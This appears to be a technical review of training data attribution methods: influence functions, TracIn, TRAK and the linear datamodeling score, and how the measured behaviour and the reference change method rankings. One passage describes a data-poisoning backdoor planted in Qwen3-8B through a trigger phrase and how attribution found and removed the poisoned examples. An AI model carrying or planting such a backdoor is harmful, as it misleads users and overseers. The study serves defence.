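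Which example is most influential can depend on which of these measures is used. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random subsets by their effects after retraining a network on the Concrete data. The rankings by mean and by variance differed by a total of 129.7 places, close to the average of about 133 for two random rankings. The rankings by mean and by Wasserstein distance differed by only 27.4 places.

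Tailor and colleagues also attribute uncertainty, but they estimate it from a single trained network. They approximate that network as a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that gives each prediction a variance. Once the network is fixed, this variance does not depend on the training labels, so relabelling an example would not change its score. The score does not measure how much retrained networks would differ.

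To estimate a change in distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on the full data and shift each by the estimated effect of removing the example. They compare the outputs before and after the shift. They estimated the shift most accurately with unrolled differentiation, the exact unrolling that SOURCE approximates. In a wider comparison, it was the only method that predicted changes in variance well.

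They also used this method to defend leave-one-out retraining, which they describe as noisy rather than broken. They removed single examples from the Concrete data and compared predicted with actual outputs on one query. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but when they compared averages over runs, it rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with several hundred. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement did not depend on matching their random choices.

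This is direct evidence that leave-one-out effects exist and that an attribution method can predict them. But it comes from one small network and one query, and hundreds of runs per removed example would be impractical for a large model.

### Influence functions without convexity

Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect unrolled differentiation to influence functions. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after step $t$ change as weight is taken off example $z$. Averaged over the choice of batches, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

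$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t+\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

When training has settled at a minimum, $r$ stops changing once $Hr=\nabla L(z)$. The solution is $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, the classical influence function.

This works even if the loss has more than one minimum. Each run can end at a different minimum, and the formula describes how that minimum would move. Averaging over runs combines these movements.

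The proof still requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable rate, the loss to be smooth, and training to converge quickly enough to a minimum instead of a saddle point. In flat directions, no curvature limits $r$, so it would grow at every step. The theorem therefore assumes that the example's gradient has no component in those directions at the minimum. It also replaces the inverse Hessian with the pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature where it is positive and ignores flat directions. Any movement in flat directions earlier in training remains as an error that the influence function can't capture.

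Tests on the Concrete data agreed with the theorem. The changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and flat directions contributed almost nothing to the measured behaviour. A second theorem gives a similar result without following the steps of training. It assumes that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with lower loss are exponentially more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the lowest losses, shifting each model by its influence function becomes the best approximation to the distribution without the example, for small changes in the example's weight.

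Both theorems concern a very small change in the weight given to training data. Neither guarantees an accurate prediction when data is removed completely, because extrapolating linearly to zero weight can still fail.

### What remains of the conclusion of Bae and colleagues

Bae and colleagues used only one cold-start run for each deletion, so part of the evidence that influence functions estimate the PBRF and not the result of retraining looks weaker. If noise dominates such runs, even perfect estimates of the average effect would have a near-zero correlation with the measured results. We therefore can't tell from the low correlations whether influence functions estimate something other than the average effect or a single run measures that effect badly.

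Other parts of their analysis do not depend on noise. The theorem of Mlodozeniec and colleagues assumes that training converges, so it does not remove the non-convergence gap. Averaging over runs also does not remove the effect of heavy damping. Mlodozeniec and colleagues set the damping equal to the weight decay used in training, so it corresponds to a term in the actual loss. When training stopped early, or the estimate uses much heavier damping, the PBRF is still the better description of what the formula computes.

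Influence functions do not predict the outcome of a single retraining run, though they may predict the average over many runs if training has converged. Even this is uncertain, because Wei and colleagues found almost no correlation between gradient-based scores and retraining from scratch on the same Concrete data. This may be because they scored a finished model, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged predictions over hundreds of trained models.

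### Explaining one model or the training procedure

The two results may differ because they answer different questions: why a particular model gave an answer, and how the data affect the models that a training procedure tends to produce. Averaging over seeds answers the second question.

If two models reached the same prediction in different ways, their most influential examples should differ, and K and Søgaard accept that influence depends on the model's state. Their results show that scores from one run poorly predict scores from another. This is a problem for someone choosing data for the next model, who needs scores that carry over, but it may not be for someone investigating a model already in use.

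Nguyen and colleagues mention that one could treat the trained model as fixed while still averaging over the models retrained without an example. For a given query, the fixed model's output is the same whichever example one removes. Subtracting it therefore shifts every score equally, and the ranking of examples still describes the average retrained model.

A reference for one particular model has to preserve more of that model's history. One way is to repeat the original run with the same initial parameters and batches, but with the example's weight set to zero. This determines what that run would have produced without the example, but the result may be fragile because a slight change to the run could lead to a different model. Another way is to start from the finished model and measure its local response, using the PBRF or further training. Local references are more stable, but they describe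 the model's current sensitivity rather than how it came to produce its output.

Even comparing the full distribution of outputs can miss an effect on individual models. Suppose a model answers 0 for half of all seeds and 1 for the other half, and removing a document would reverse the answer for every seed. The split would still be half and half, so the mean, the variance and the Wasserstein distance would show no influence, although every model's answer depended on the document. Only comparing runs with the same seed, with and without the document, would reveal this.

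Conversely, an example may have a clear average effect but make no difference to the particular model in use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on examples whose effect is consistent across runs. These avoid the conflict because their average effect also holds for most individual models. They were rare in those experiments, so for most pairs an evaluator has to decide, before choosing a reference, whether the scores should describe the training procedure or a particular model.

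## How the measured behaviour and the change to the data alter the ranking

The correct ranking depends on other decisions besides the choice between one model and the training procedure. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Zhe Li and colleagues argue that attribution methods often disagree because they answer different questions, although critics commonly blame poor approximation. If Li and colleagues are right, two methods can rank the same examples differently without either being wrong.

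### Three choices that define an influence

Li and colleagues define influence by the measured behaviour, here written $B$, a change to the data and a training process. The change may be removing an example or giving it more weight. The training process turns that change into a new model, for instance by full retraining or by a single gradient step. If $\theta$ is the trained model and $\theta_k$ the model that results from changing example $k$, the influence of $k$ on query $q$ is

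$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta)\big],$$

averaged over any randomness in training. Together the three choices fix a method's target. We can measure its approximation error only against a reference that makes the same choices, as the PBRF does for influence functions.

The main families of methods fit into this scheme as follows.

| Method | Behaviour | Change to the data | Training process |
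|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | Output of a linear layer on the query | Add an auxiliary loss | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Add weight | One gradient step |
| TracIn and other trajectory methods | Query loss | Add weight | Sum over the steps of training |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Add a very small weight | Local re-optimisation |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour | Remove the example | Retraining |

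BM25 can't be placed in the table because it ignores the model, and representation similarity can be placed there only through a construction. Li and colleagues freeze the model's representation $\phi$, add a linear output $w^\top\phi(x)$, and take one gradient step that raises this output on the training example $x_k$. The step adds $\eta\,\phi(x_k)$ to $w$, so the output on the query rises by $\eta\,\phi(q)^\top\phi(x_k)$, which is exactly the similarity score times a constant. However, nobody trains models this way, and the construction doesn't use the example's label.

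For the gradient-based methods, the local score splits into factors:

$$-\,s_B^{\top}\,\big(J_q\,R\,J_k^{\top}\big)\,s_\ell .$$

Here $s_B$ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the model's outputs on the query, and $s_\ell$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's outputs on the training example. $J_q$ and $J_k$ are the Jacobians of those outputs with respect to the parameters. $R$ depends on the training process. It is the learning rate times the identity matrix for one gradient step, and the inverse Hessian for re-optimisation. Replacing Grad-Dot with an influence function therefore changes only $R$, and replacing the query loss with a logit changes only $s_B$.

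Changing $s_B$ alone can reorder the examples. Suppose a model gives a query logits of 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C, and A is correct. One training example raises all three logits by 1, another raises only A's logit by 0.5, and a third lowers only C's logit by 1. The first example has the largest effect on A's logit, but it has no effect on the loss because it leaves every probability unchanged. The second lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.27, and the third lowers it from 0.41 to 0.35. The third example doesn't change the hard margin, which is A's logit minus the highest wrong logit, because the highest wrong logit is B's.

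### Exact answers on a small model

Li and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of asking a different question from the effect of a bad approximation, so they used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. With a penalty on large weights, this model has a single optimum, which let them compute its responses to changes in the data almost exactly. They trained it on 20,000 images and ranked 1,000 candidates for each of 1,000 queries, varying one choice at a time. They repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

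They compared rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Rankings compared | FashionMNIST, $\tau$ | FashionMNIST, overlap of top 5% | CIFAR-10, $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% | 0.944 |
| Loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% | 0.501 |
| Removal and adding weight 0.001 | 0.914 | 79% | −0.052 |
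| Removal and adding weight 0.1 | 0.771 | 59% | 0.060 |
| One step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% | 0.970 |
| One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 38% | 0.058 |

The soft margin is the correct logit minus a smooth maximum of the others, which equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a correct-class probability $p$. A higher $p$ always lowers the loss and raises the soft margin, so both give the same ranking. For the same reason, changing the query's loss to the negative log-odds multiplies all its scores by the same number. Yu and colleagues applied this change to training tokens, which altered the rankings because those tokens have different probabilities.

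Li and colleagues prove this equivalence for one query and one outcome per training example, but it can fail when we average over training runs, as their definition of influence does. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 in every run after removing example X, but after removing example Y it is 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.2 in the other half. Y is then more helpful by average loss, which is 0.86 without Y and 0.69 without X, but X is more helpful by average soft margin, which is 0 without X and 0.41 without Y. Averaging over several queries can also break the equivalence.

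The most striking result is that the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings are almost uncorrelated ($\tau$ near zero), even though both use the same behaviour. But they share 38% of their top 50 candidates, compared with 5% expected by chance, so they agree much more at the top of the list than across the list as a whole.

Removing an example and reweighting it differ less than they may appear to in the table. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, each image has a weight of 0.00005, so adding a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies. With an added weight of 0.00001, the agreement with removal was 0.980.

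The CIFAR-10 results for removal need a different explanation. Li and colleagues see the same qualitative patterns as on FashionMNIST, but the correlation is near zero at both weights instead of falling as the weight grows. The estimated effects also had the same sign for only 5% to 11% of the examples, far fewer than expected by chance. One possible cause is that the network had not converged. Further training would then shift the query loss in the same direction whether an example was removed or given more weight, and reversing the sign for removal would make the two effects look opposite. If so, the discrepancy comes from the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues described, not from a difference between removal and reweighting.

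Li and colleagues also held all three choices fixed to measure approximation error alone. When the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, first-order estimates of a gradient step ranked examples less accurately as the step grew. They stayed accurate for the logit, which is linear in the parameters of a logistic regression. Inverse-Hessian scores also became less accurate as the added weight grew. Differing choices and approximation error can therefore each make rankings disagree, even in a convex model. The experiment does not show how much each contributes in a large network, where nobody can compute the exact rankings.

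### Wrong labels in CIFAR-10

In the practical tests, Li and colleagues varied the measured behaviour and judged the scores by a downstream result. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had wrong labels. Each method then ranked the training images by their estimated harm to the model's performance on 5,000 separate query images with verified labels. Earlier tests of this kind mostly used self-influence instead.

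The table gives the AUPRC, followed by the share of wrong labels in the top 1% of the ranking. The influence functions use the LiSSA solver.

| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.401 / 0.843 | 0.345 / 0.995 | 0.402 / 0.899 |
| TracIn | 0.349 / 0.810 | 0.602 / 0.970 | 0.468 / 0.902 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 / 0.964 | 0.421 / 0.995 | 0.587 / 0.992 |

AUPRC was 0.198 for random ranking and 0.216 for representation similarity. Switching from the usual loss to the logit moved TracIn from last place to first but lowered LiSSA's score. An evaluator would therefore choose LiSSA after testing only the loss, but TracIn after testing only the logit.

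The best behaviour to measure also depends on how far down the list the user reads. In the top 1%, about 450 images, all three methods found the highest share of wrong labels when they used the logit, even though Grad-Dot and LiSSA had their lowest AUPRC with it.

TracIn did best when the measured behaviour was the logit, at every label-noise level from 5% to 40% and in all four network architectures. LiSSA did best with the loss when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, and with the hard margin at higher noise levels. A user would rarely know the noise level before choosing which behaviour to measure.

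Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% of each ranking and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points for TracIn with the logit, 1.1 for TracIn with the loss and 2.2 for LiSSA with the hard margin. Some of the smaller differences may be training noise, since removing a random 1% of the images apparently lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the 1.7 points lost by removing a random 10%. Li and colleagues attribute the instability at 1% to noise in the highest scores, but that can't explain the result for random removal, which doesn't use scores.

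### Wrong answers, wrong explanations and a backdoor

The language-model experiment used Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each response consists of an explanation followed by the letter of an answer. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 had a correct explanation but the wrong letter, and another 500 had the right letter but an explanation taken from a different question. In one of the latter, the question is about words and the explanation is that water is wet.

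Which behaviour was better to measure depended on the fault. For wrong answers, the answer's logit and its margin over the best alternative gave AUPRCs of 0.64 to 0.94, while the loss on the explanation gave 0.11 to 0.13, barely above chance. For wrong explanations, Grad-Dot scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The same pattern held for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

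This demonstration is clear, but its design made the result likely, because the best behaviour to measure in each case covered the part of the response that the researchers had corrupted. A developer who does not know where a fault lies cannot choose the matching behaviour in advance. The loss on the whole response, a natural default, detected wrong explanations better than wrong answers, probably because averaging over many tokens dilutes the signal from a one-letter answer.

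Li and colleagues also added the signals $s_B$ and $s_\ell$ to representation similarity. With both signals, its AUPRC for wrong answers rose from 0.100 to 0.984. With either signal alone, it was 0.052 in most layers. They read this as a failure, but 0.052 is the lowest possible AUPRC when a tenth of the examples are bad. One signal was therefore enough to separate nearly all the wrong answers from the rest, although it put them at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top.

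The third test used a backdoor in which the trigger "calibration protocol" leads to a wrong answer if the prompt mentions a "Review Set", but not if it mentions a "Practice Set". The training data held 500 poisoned examples, 500 harmless ones that contained the trigger, and 4,000 clean ones. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts designed to activate it, and accuracy on the harmless controls was about 94%. The table gives the AUPRC for finding the poisoned examples, where chance is about 0.1.

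| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

Choosing a better behaviour to measure greatly improved TracIn's results, but the other methods still performed poorly. Representation similarity averaged 0.492 and varied widely between seeds, and 21% of its 500 top-ranked examples were harmless ones containing the trigger.

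Retraining without the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest by answer logit cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing every poisoned example cut it to 5.0%. TracIn with the answer margin found only 75% of the poisoned examples, but removing the examples it selected was just as effective, so finding the remaining quarter made no difference to the attack.

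The retraining results can also be noisy. The examples that LESS chose by response loss included only 11% of the poison, about as much as a random choice would, yet the average success rate fell to 62% after retraining without them, with a standard deviation of 29 points over three runs. The backdoor probably failed to form in one of those runs. TracIn's result is more convincing because it varied by less than one point.

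Li and colleagues then varied the prompt and the attributed answer in the backdoor test. When they kept the triggered prompt but attributed the correct answer instead of the harmful one, TracIn's AUPRC with the answer logit fell from 0.872 to 0.061. The poisoned examples make the correct answer less likely, so they should rank near the bottom. With the harmful answer as the target but no trigger in the prompt, the AUPRC was 0.308.

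Measuring the answer logit also helped TracIn on the other two models, but less reliably. TracIn scored 0.855 on Gemma. On Llama, which had learned the backdoor only weakly, it scored 0.464, while representation similarity scored 0.626.

### When a differentiable measure replaces the real one

Users often care about behaviours that have no useful gradient, such as whether an answer is correct, and gradient-based methods cannot score these directly. *Concept Influence* (2026), which uses interpretability tools for attribution, allows any behaviour that is a differentiable function of the weights.

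Besides being differentiable, a substitute for correctness can be easier for a linear model to predict. *Datamodels* (2022) uses the hard margin instead of correctness, partly because a least-squares linear model handles two-valued outcomes poorly. For TRAK, Park and colleagues chose the log-odds because a linear datamodel approximates it well. Evaluators who use the LDS on these quantities therefore test methods on a behaviour chosen partly because adding up the effects of individual training examples predicts it well. A high score does not guarantee that a method can predict which answers will change from right to wrong.

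Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Behavior to Provenance* with NanoTabPFN, a small tabular foundation model. Such models are pre-trained on many synthetic tables and then predict labels for new ones. The researchers trained NanoTabPFN on 5,000 synthetic tasks and measured its average ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model scores a positive case above a negative one. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore attributed the cross-entropy loss instead, but still measured ROC-AUC after retraining the model without selected tasks.

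Removing the 5% of tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. When 10% of tasks were removed, ROC-AUC fell by 0.012 with influence functions, 0.005 with TracIn, and 0.004 with both TRAK and random removal. The substitute preserved enough information to beat random removal, but the effects are small.

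The experiment cannot show why TracIn and TRAK did worse. They may have estimated the effect on cross-entropy badly, or estimated it well for tasks that had little effect on ROC-AUC. Cross-entropy can change without changing ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. Doubling all of a binary classifier's logits, for example, changes its cross-entropy but not that order. Reporting the retrained models' cross-entropy too would distinguish between the two explanations without more training.

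The generator also recorded how it made each synthetic task, including whether the task contained a misleading shortcut. When Bouadi and colleagues attributed the model's behaviour on data with shortcuts, shortcut tasks appeared in TracIn's top 5% at 1.81 times their normal rate, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But when they removed only shortcut tasks, the ones influence functions chose lowered performance by about 0.03 more than random shortcut tasks did, compared with 0.023 for TracIn's choices. A shortcut label therefore did not prove that the model depended on the task.

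A substitute closer to the behaviour of interest is not always better either. Diffusion models generate images by learning to predict the noise added to a picture, so the natural behaviour to attribute is their training loss. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that gradients of seemingly unjustified functions, such as the squared size of the network's output, consistently gave a higher LDS than gradients of the loss. Park, Lai and colleagues explain that the loss depends on randomly drawn noise, so its gradients need extensive averaging. A function that measures something else can give a higher LDS because its gradients are less noisy. This complicates the advice to align the behaviour used for scoring with the one the user cares about, because the aligned choice may have a larger approximation error.

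### Learners that collect their own data

In every case so far, removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged, but this isn't true in reinforcement learning, or in post-training where a language model's current version generates later training data. There, an early observation changes the learner, which then collects different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define the observation's effect. Replay changes the observation's weight but trains on the same later data, while recollection also lets the changed learner collect new data.

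These can have opposite signs. Consider a learner that chooses arm 1 with probability $p$ and arm 0 otherwise. After a reward of 1 at learning rate $\eta$, it adds $\eta/p$ to the log-odds of $p$ if it chose arm 1, or subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$ if it chose arm 0. In Rege's proof, $p$ starts at 1/4, and a rewarded choice of arm 1 raises it to exactly 1/2. For simplicity, suppose that both arms always pay 1 and that $\eta=2$ in the second round. The final probability of arm 1 is then 0.982 if the learner chooses that arm in the second round and 0.018 if it chooses the other, for an average of 0.5.

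If the first observation gets 18% more weight, $p$ is 0.55 before the second round. The final probability becomes 0.979 after arm 1 and 0.014 after arm 0, both slightly lower than before. Replay keeps the two choices equally likely, so the average falls to 0.497 and the first observation seems to have worked against arm 1. But the changed learner would choose arm 1 in 55% of cases, which raises the average to 0.545.

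Rege proves that the effect under recollection equals the average replay effect plus a correction for the change in later data. In general, one cannot recover the correction from replay, even by replaying every possible sequence, because replay does not show how the environment would respond to a different learner. The correction can be computed from logged data if the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions and the probabilities of those choices are known. One then reweights each logged sequence by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to produce it.

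The reversal depends on large updates. With a small learning rate $\eta$ and choice probabilities kept away from 0 and 1, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$. Rege also defines intermediate targets in which the change affects later data for a limited number of rounds, after which the data follow their original distribution. Evaluators can therefore use retraining on the stored data from an adaptive run as a valid reference for replay, but it may give the wrong sign for recollection.

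### What a matched reference leaves open

A comparison of accuracy is fair only if each method and its reference share a target, as Li and colleagues argue, but such comparisons cannot rank methods with different targets. Representation similarity has no approximation error under the construction Li and colleagues devised for it, yet it was close to random at finding wrong labels. LiSSA, which only approximates its target, did far better.

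The paper's practical results also fit less neatly into the scheme than its controlled ones. The paper recommends choosing the behaviour and the method together, because using the logit helped TracIn and hurt LiSSA on the same labels. But if the behaviour expresses what the user wants to know, it should not depend on the method. In those tests the behaviour is partly a setting to tune, like damping, and may compensate for a method's weaknesses. Without exact references for these networks, we cannot tell how much of TracIn's gain came from measuring a behaviour closer to what the user wants to know and how much from measuring one that is easier to estimate.

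The behaviour and the change to the data used in an evaluation have to match the purpose of the attribution. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the whole data mixture are different changes, and that an estimate of the effect of one does not justify making another. Documents that taught a model a skill may add little once it has learned the skill, while others become useful only after the model has learned what they presuppose. Someone choosing the next training data therefore needs to know how training on a document would affect the current model, which cannot be inferred from the document's past contribution.

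Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a small language model. Training without the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They then adjusted the scores to pick out passages specific to toxic text and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency. Because they changed both the scores and the intervention, the result does not isolate the effect of either, but it shows that attribution may have found something useful even when deleting whole documents gives disappointing results.

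## Does success on one criterion predict success on another?

If the four criteria ranked methods in the same order, evaluators could use the one that takes the least compute and skip the rest. In the MNIST experiments of the *dattri* benchmark, a search for wrong labels needs no models besides those a method uses to compute its scores, while the LDS needs another 50 retrained models and leave-one-out retraining needs 5,000. If the rankings agreed, improving a method's match to the PBRF, where errors are easy to measure, would also probably make the method more useful.

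### From the local response to retraining

At a given damping, the influence function has one exact value, and solvers differ in how closely they approximate it. Comparing solvers at the same damping therefore shows whether approximating the local response more accurately also improves predictions of retraining. Keeping the damping fixed matters because raising it improves agreement with the PBRF without necessarily improving those predictions.

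Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, made this comparison. For a query with gradient $g$, the solver has to find the vector $x$ for which $(G+\lambda I)x=g$. LiSSA approaches it by repeated corrections:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\big[(G+\lambda I)x_k-g\big].$$

In a direction with curvature $c$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\alpha(c+\lambda)$. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and damping $\lambda$ of 0.001, the error halves at every step where the curvature is 5, but about 98% of it remains after 100 steps where the curvature is 0.001. Stopping after 100 steps therefore gives an accurate solution only in the high-curvature directions.

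EK-FAC gives an answer at once, but its simplifying assumptions make the answer slightly wrong, and more computation doesn't improve it. The new method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and makes LiSSA's corrections, multiplying each one by EK-FAC's approximate inverse so that progress is more even across steep and flat directions. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, whereas LiSSA may need thousands.

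The researchers compared EK-FAC and ASTRA on small regression datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on WikiText-2. ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every setting, both for influence functions and for SOURCE. Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several models. The gain was largest for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, because EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers. The LDS there rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA, but only the ASTRA figure appears to be averaged over several models, so the change of solver accounts for only part of the increase.

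Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also examined where the gain comes from, using MNIST and FashionMNIST. They sorted directions by curvature and recomputed the scores with only the steeper ones, and the LDS fell considerably. They also found that the LDS kept rising as the solver worked on the flat directions, after the steep ones had settled. They followed only one query in each case, but the pattern fits the arithmetic above.

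These results seem to conflict with the ResNet-20 figures of Bae and colleagues, in which the solver contributed almost nothing to the mismatch with retraining. That mismatch is the distance between two networks' outputs after one deletion. Much of it can come from changes that affect every retrained model similarly, such as longer training, and so don't change the models' order. The LDS depends only on that order, and averaging over seeds removes much of the noise. An improvement too small to affect the distance can therefore still affect the LDS. Bae and colleagues also used a different solver, LiSSA, whereas the comparison here starts from EK-FAC.

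### Which approximation costs the most

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) went in four steps from the exact Hessian to an approximation that takes less compute. The first step replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second drops all curvature between layers, so that each layer has its own block. The third approximates each block with EK-FAC. The fourth drops EK-FAC's correction of the eigenvalues, which leaves a cruder method called K-FAC.

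They used networks small enough for the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. To measure the error of a substitute $\hat H$, they took the gradient $v$ of each training example, multiplied it by the substitute's inverse and then by the true Hessian, and checked how far the result was from $v$:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v_i-v_i\rVert^2}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}.$$

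The LDS calculation used 50 models trained on each of 100 random halves of the data, or 5,000 models per setting. The two measures generally gave the same order, with the exact Hessian best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the separate blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences in LDS shrank as training approached convergence and grew with depth.

However, the steps that added the most error were often not the ones that lowered LDS the most. Each cell in the table below gives a step's share of the total error added between the Hessian and K-FAC, then its share of the total LDS lost, both in percent. The networks have eight layers of 16 units.

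| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 / 72 | 3 / 19 | 0 / 5 |
| Gauss-Newton to separate blocks | 7 / 13 | 13 / 26 | 8 / 47 |
| Separate blocks to EK-FAC | 30 / −2 | 27 / 30 | 51 / 9 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 / 18 | 58 / 24 | 41 / 39 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between K-FAC's eigenvalues and the corrected ones accounts for most of the error and most of the loss in attribution quality (LDS), but their figures support only the claim about error. The mismatch contributed the largest share of the error in six of the eight combinations of training time, depth and width. It never accounted for more than 46% of the loss in LDS, and it caused the largest loss in only two combinations. Early in training, replacing the Hessian lowered LDS the most, and after 1,000 epochs, removing curvature between layers did.

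The mismatch arises partly because some errors don't change the order of the scores. If a substitute overestimated the curvature by a factor of two in every direction, all the scores would halve. The error would be 0.25, but the LDS would not change. An error that affects some directions more than others can be smaller overall and still reorder the examples.

The damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact linear approximation to the PBRF, so replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix should bring the scores closer to the PBRF. In the 10-epoch result, that replacement accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lost LDS. A method can therefore get closer to the local target that Bae and colleagues proposed while predicting the results of retraining less well.

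This counterexample is tentative. Hong and colleagues warn that the uncertainty was considerable for deep networks and for short training, and this case involves both. They also used no damping and discarded directions whose curvature was below 0.0001 in absolute value. Since flat directions mattered so much in the ASTRA experiments, a different cut-off might have changed the results. Neither study computed the PBRF, so the evidence linking PBRF agreement to the LDS is indirect.

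### From retraining to finding wrong labels

*dattri* tested the same methods with leave-one-out retraining, the LDS and a search for wrong labels. It used a logistic regression and a three-layer network on 5,000 MNIST images, and added larger image, music and text models for some of the tests. It reported each method's best result from a small search over its settings.

On logistic regression, leave-one-out retraining and the LDS agreed. The developers graded each method as similar to random, better than random or much better than random, and each of the nine methods got the same grade on both tests. The leaders on both were three versions of the influence function and TRAK. The search for wrong labels did not single out this group, because eight of the nine methods earned the top grade on it.

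On neural networks, the results depended on the test. No method predicted leave-one-out retraining, but several had an LDS above zero on the same MNIST network, and TRAK averaged over 50 models had the highest. TRAK was also the best at finding wrong labels. In both the LDS test and the label test on a ResNet-9, only TRAK had a meaningful score.

An evaluator who only wanted to know the best method could thus have relied on the label test, but the test was less reliable for the other methods. Representer points and Arnoldi, a fast version of the influence function, found wrong labels better than chance in neural networks, although their LDS was about zero. Grad-Cos had an LDS above zero but could not find wrong labels, even in the logistic regression.

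*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found more consistent results when it computed scores on untrained, randomly initialised models and judged them by the LDS and by label detection. TRAK did best on both tests, influence functions and TracIn were weaker but better than random, and representer points were close to random. However, two tests can agree more easily on four methods that differ this widely than on methods that perform similarly.

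Success at finding wrong labels is also weak evidence that a method's scores approximate retraining. Bae and colleagues' experiment with self-influence, in which the PBRF found most of the wrong labels, had already suggested this.

### From retraining to choosing data

The limited-access study also compared two sets of TRAK scores for GPT-2, one computed before fine-tuning on WikiText-2 and one after. The scores from before fine-tuning had the higher LDS, 0.182 against 0.161. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of training examples with the highest scores in each set. Both selections led to a lower evaluation loss than a random one, but they did about equally well, so the higher LDS did not bring a better selection here.

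The scores from before fine-tuning may have done well because selection depends partly on the starting model. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained GPT-2, so gradients computed there describe the first steps of training on the selected data.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, asked how small a model can be and still yield useful scores for a larger one. They computed TRAK scores on small proxy models and tested them on the large model. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were even smaller than that.

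For data selection, they used scores from proxy language models of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters. With each proxy's scores, they chose pre-training data for a 760-million-parameter language model, which they tested on LAMBADA and on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Every selection beat random data by a wide margin. The benefit held until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

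Proxies could be much smaller before the LDS fell than before data selection got worse, but the two experiments used different kinds of model and data. The selection experiment also tested only three proxy sizes, trained with roughly all, 1/4 and 1/34 of the full compute, so it gives only a loose estimate of where the decline begins.

Khaddaj and colleagues found that how well a small proxy model predicts a large model's losses also depends on the task. They trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets. Across the datasets, the losses of a proxy trained with 175 times less compute explained 97% of the variance in the large model's losses on LAMBADA, but only 65% on SQuAD. A proxy that is good enough for choosing data for one task may therefore not be good enough for another.

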